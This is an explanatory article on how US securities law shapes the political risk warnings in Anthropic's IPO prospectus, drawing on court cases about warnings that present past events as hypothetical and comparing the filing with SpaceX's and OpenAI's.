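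Buyers can sue the company, the directors, the officers who signed the statement, and the underwriters, who include Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. They do not have to prove anyone meant to deceive them. If the statement was materially false, the company has very few defenses, even if the mistake was innocent. The other defendants can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and believed the statement was true. The chief executive has to sign, so Amodei could be personally liable for a misleading warning about his own reputation.

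Damages depend on how far the shares have fallen below the offering price. If Anthropic's shares stood at $73 when buyers sued, $10 below the offering price, the theoretical maximum for the 1.127 billion shares in the offering would be about $11.3 billion. Anthropic could reduce that by proving that something else caused the fall, such as a general slump in AI stocks.

This liability is a large part of why risk sections are so long. The underwriters share it, so their lawyers have the same reason as the company's lawyers to add warnings.

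In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor for companies that are already public, covering forward-looking statements, such as revenue forecasts, if they come with meaningful warnings. Congress excluded statements made in connection with an IPO, so Anthropic cannot use the safe harbor to defend its prospectus, though it may be able to use it for later forecasts.

Courts still apply an older rule that specific warnings can keep a prediction from being misleading. One of the leading cases involved Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. Investors who had bought $675 million of bonds to pay for the casino sued after it ran into financial trouble. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled against them because the prospectus had warned in detail that the casino might not earn enough to pay its debts. The court added that a vague, general disclaimer would not normally be enough. Anthropic's lawyers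 therefore had good reason to mention the Pentagon's label and the export controls specifically.

### Risks that have already come true

A warning can mislead investors if the company describes something as a possibility after it has happened. In the best-known case, Google discovered in 2018 that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. Alphabet did not tell investors, and stated in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit let a shareholder lawsuit proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

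The same court went further in a 2023 case about Facebook. Facebook had warned that misuse of its users' data could harm the business, although it already knew that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused that data. Facebook argued that a risk factor describes the future and implies nothing about the past, and that the incident had not yet hurt the business when it gave the warning. The judges let the claim over those warnings go ahead. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

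Other courts have been more lenient. In a 2015 case about the restaurant company Yum Brands, the Sixth Circuit thought reasonable investors would not read a warning about future harm as a description of the present. But Anthropic is in San Francisco, where the Ninth Circuit's stricter view applies in federal court. Shareholders in the Alphabet and Facebook cases also had to show that the companies misled them knowingly or recklessly, which Section 11 does not require.

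The lawsuit over Facebook's 2012 IPO is a closer parallel. Facebook had warned that people's move to mobile phones might slow its revenue growth, and shareholders said this had already happened. A federal judge in New York let the case go ahead in 2013, and Facebook settled five years later for $35 million, about 0.2% of the $16 billion the offering raised. A company can be liable for this kind of wording, but the cost may be much smaller than the theoretical maximum.

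Anthropic's statement that its positions and its executives' remarks "have attracted, and may continue to attract" criticism fits these rulings well, because it discloses past criticism as well as the risk of more. If Trump insults Amodei again, shareholders would have little basis to complain that the company had presented criticism as hypothetical.

The warning's weakness is the word "criticism", which is mild for what the government had done. But courts read a prospectus as a whole, and Anthropic disclosed Trump's order and the Pentagon's label elsewhere in it, so a lawsuit over this one word would probably fail.

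A sentence from the draft looks less safe. After describing Trump's order and the Pentagon's label, Anthropic wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions attributable to these events", according to Business Standard. It stated the events as facts but the losses only as a possibility, even though its lawyer had told a judge in March that customers had already cut contracts or halted talks because of the dispute.

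Anthropic has a good answer, which is that it meant "material" losses. The two affected deals with known dollar figures totaled only $55 million, so it could truthfully write that material losses had not happened yet. But the lawyer had also said the chief financial officer expected the government's actions to cost hundreds of millions to billions of dollars in 2026. If the company had already lost billions by 18 November, "may" would have been misleading unless it disclosed the losses elsewhere in the prospectus.

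There is no public evidence that losses on that scale had occurred. The lawyer's examples were also in the news in March, and Section 11 does not protect a buyer who knew the truth when buying. The biggest difference from the Alphabet and Facebook cases, where shareholders said the companies had kept the facts from them, is that Anthropic's dispute was highly public, though its full effect on sales was not.

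### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX told investors that strong relationships with US government agencies were critical to its business. According to Deccan Chronicle, the company warned that if those relationships worsened, it might struggle to keep existing work and win new contracts. Almost any large contractor could give the same warning.

SpaceX had its own reason to include the warning. In June 2025, a year before its IPO, Trump threatened to cancel Elon Musk's government contracts during a public quarrel, though the two men later made up. SpaceX still had its government business, so it could reasonably describe a serious break as something that might happen.

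Anthropic could not have used the same wording. It had already lost its Pentagon contracts, so warning that the relationship might get worse would have been the kind of statement that got Alphabet into trouble. Anthropic instead cited specific orders and the two models that Commerce had restricted.

OpenAI would be a better comparison because it sells similar products and deals with many of the same agencies. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported in June that the company had confidentially submitted an S-1 but had not decided when to go public. No outlet seems to have reported a public version of the filing since then.

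OpenAI's filing, when it appears, will provide a fairly simple way to test whether Anthropic's more general warnings reflect its own position. If OpenAI also warns of political backlash and selective enforcement, such warnings may just be standard for AI companies now. They will look more specific to Anthropic if OpenAI warns only that new laws could raise its costs. But OpenAI's lawyers will have read Anthropic's filing and may copy parts of it to be safe.

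### What investors can learn from the warnings

The general political warnings contained little news for someone who had followed the dispute. Semafor's parody, published more than six weeks before the public filing, already included an unpopular "key man" and trouble with regulators. The warnings were more useful to people who knew Anthropic mainly as the maker of Claude, probably including many individual investors.

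Research on annual reports suggests that risk factors inform investors. Campbell and colleagues found in a 2014 study that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them, and that investors appeared to take the information into account. Hope, Hu and Lu found in 2016 that the market reacted more strongly to specific risk factors than to vague ones. Both studies covered companies that were already public, so the findings may not apply fully to an IPO, where no market price exists before the filing.

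The facts stated in Anthropic's warnings are more useful to investors than the warnings themselves. For example, Anthropic says government agencies account for less than 1% of its revenue, and it could be liable if that were materially wrong. The warning about nationalization is much less informative because Anthropic risks almost nothing by including it.

Because of the rulings on hypothetical risks, small differences in wording are also informative. A careful lawyer would avoid writing that something "could" happen if it already had, at least if it was material. Anthropic's warning that officials could target its employees' visas therefore suggests that no serious case had occurred by 18 November. But the lawyers may have made a mistake or thought an incident too small to mention.

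Anthropic will have to update its risk factors in its first annual report, due in early 2027. If the warning about visas or the one about lost revenue then changes from "could" or "may" to "has", investors will learn more from that change than from most of the original 94 pages.
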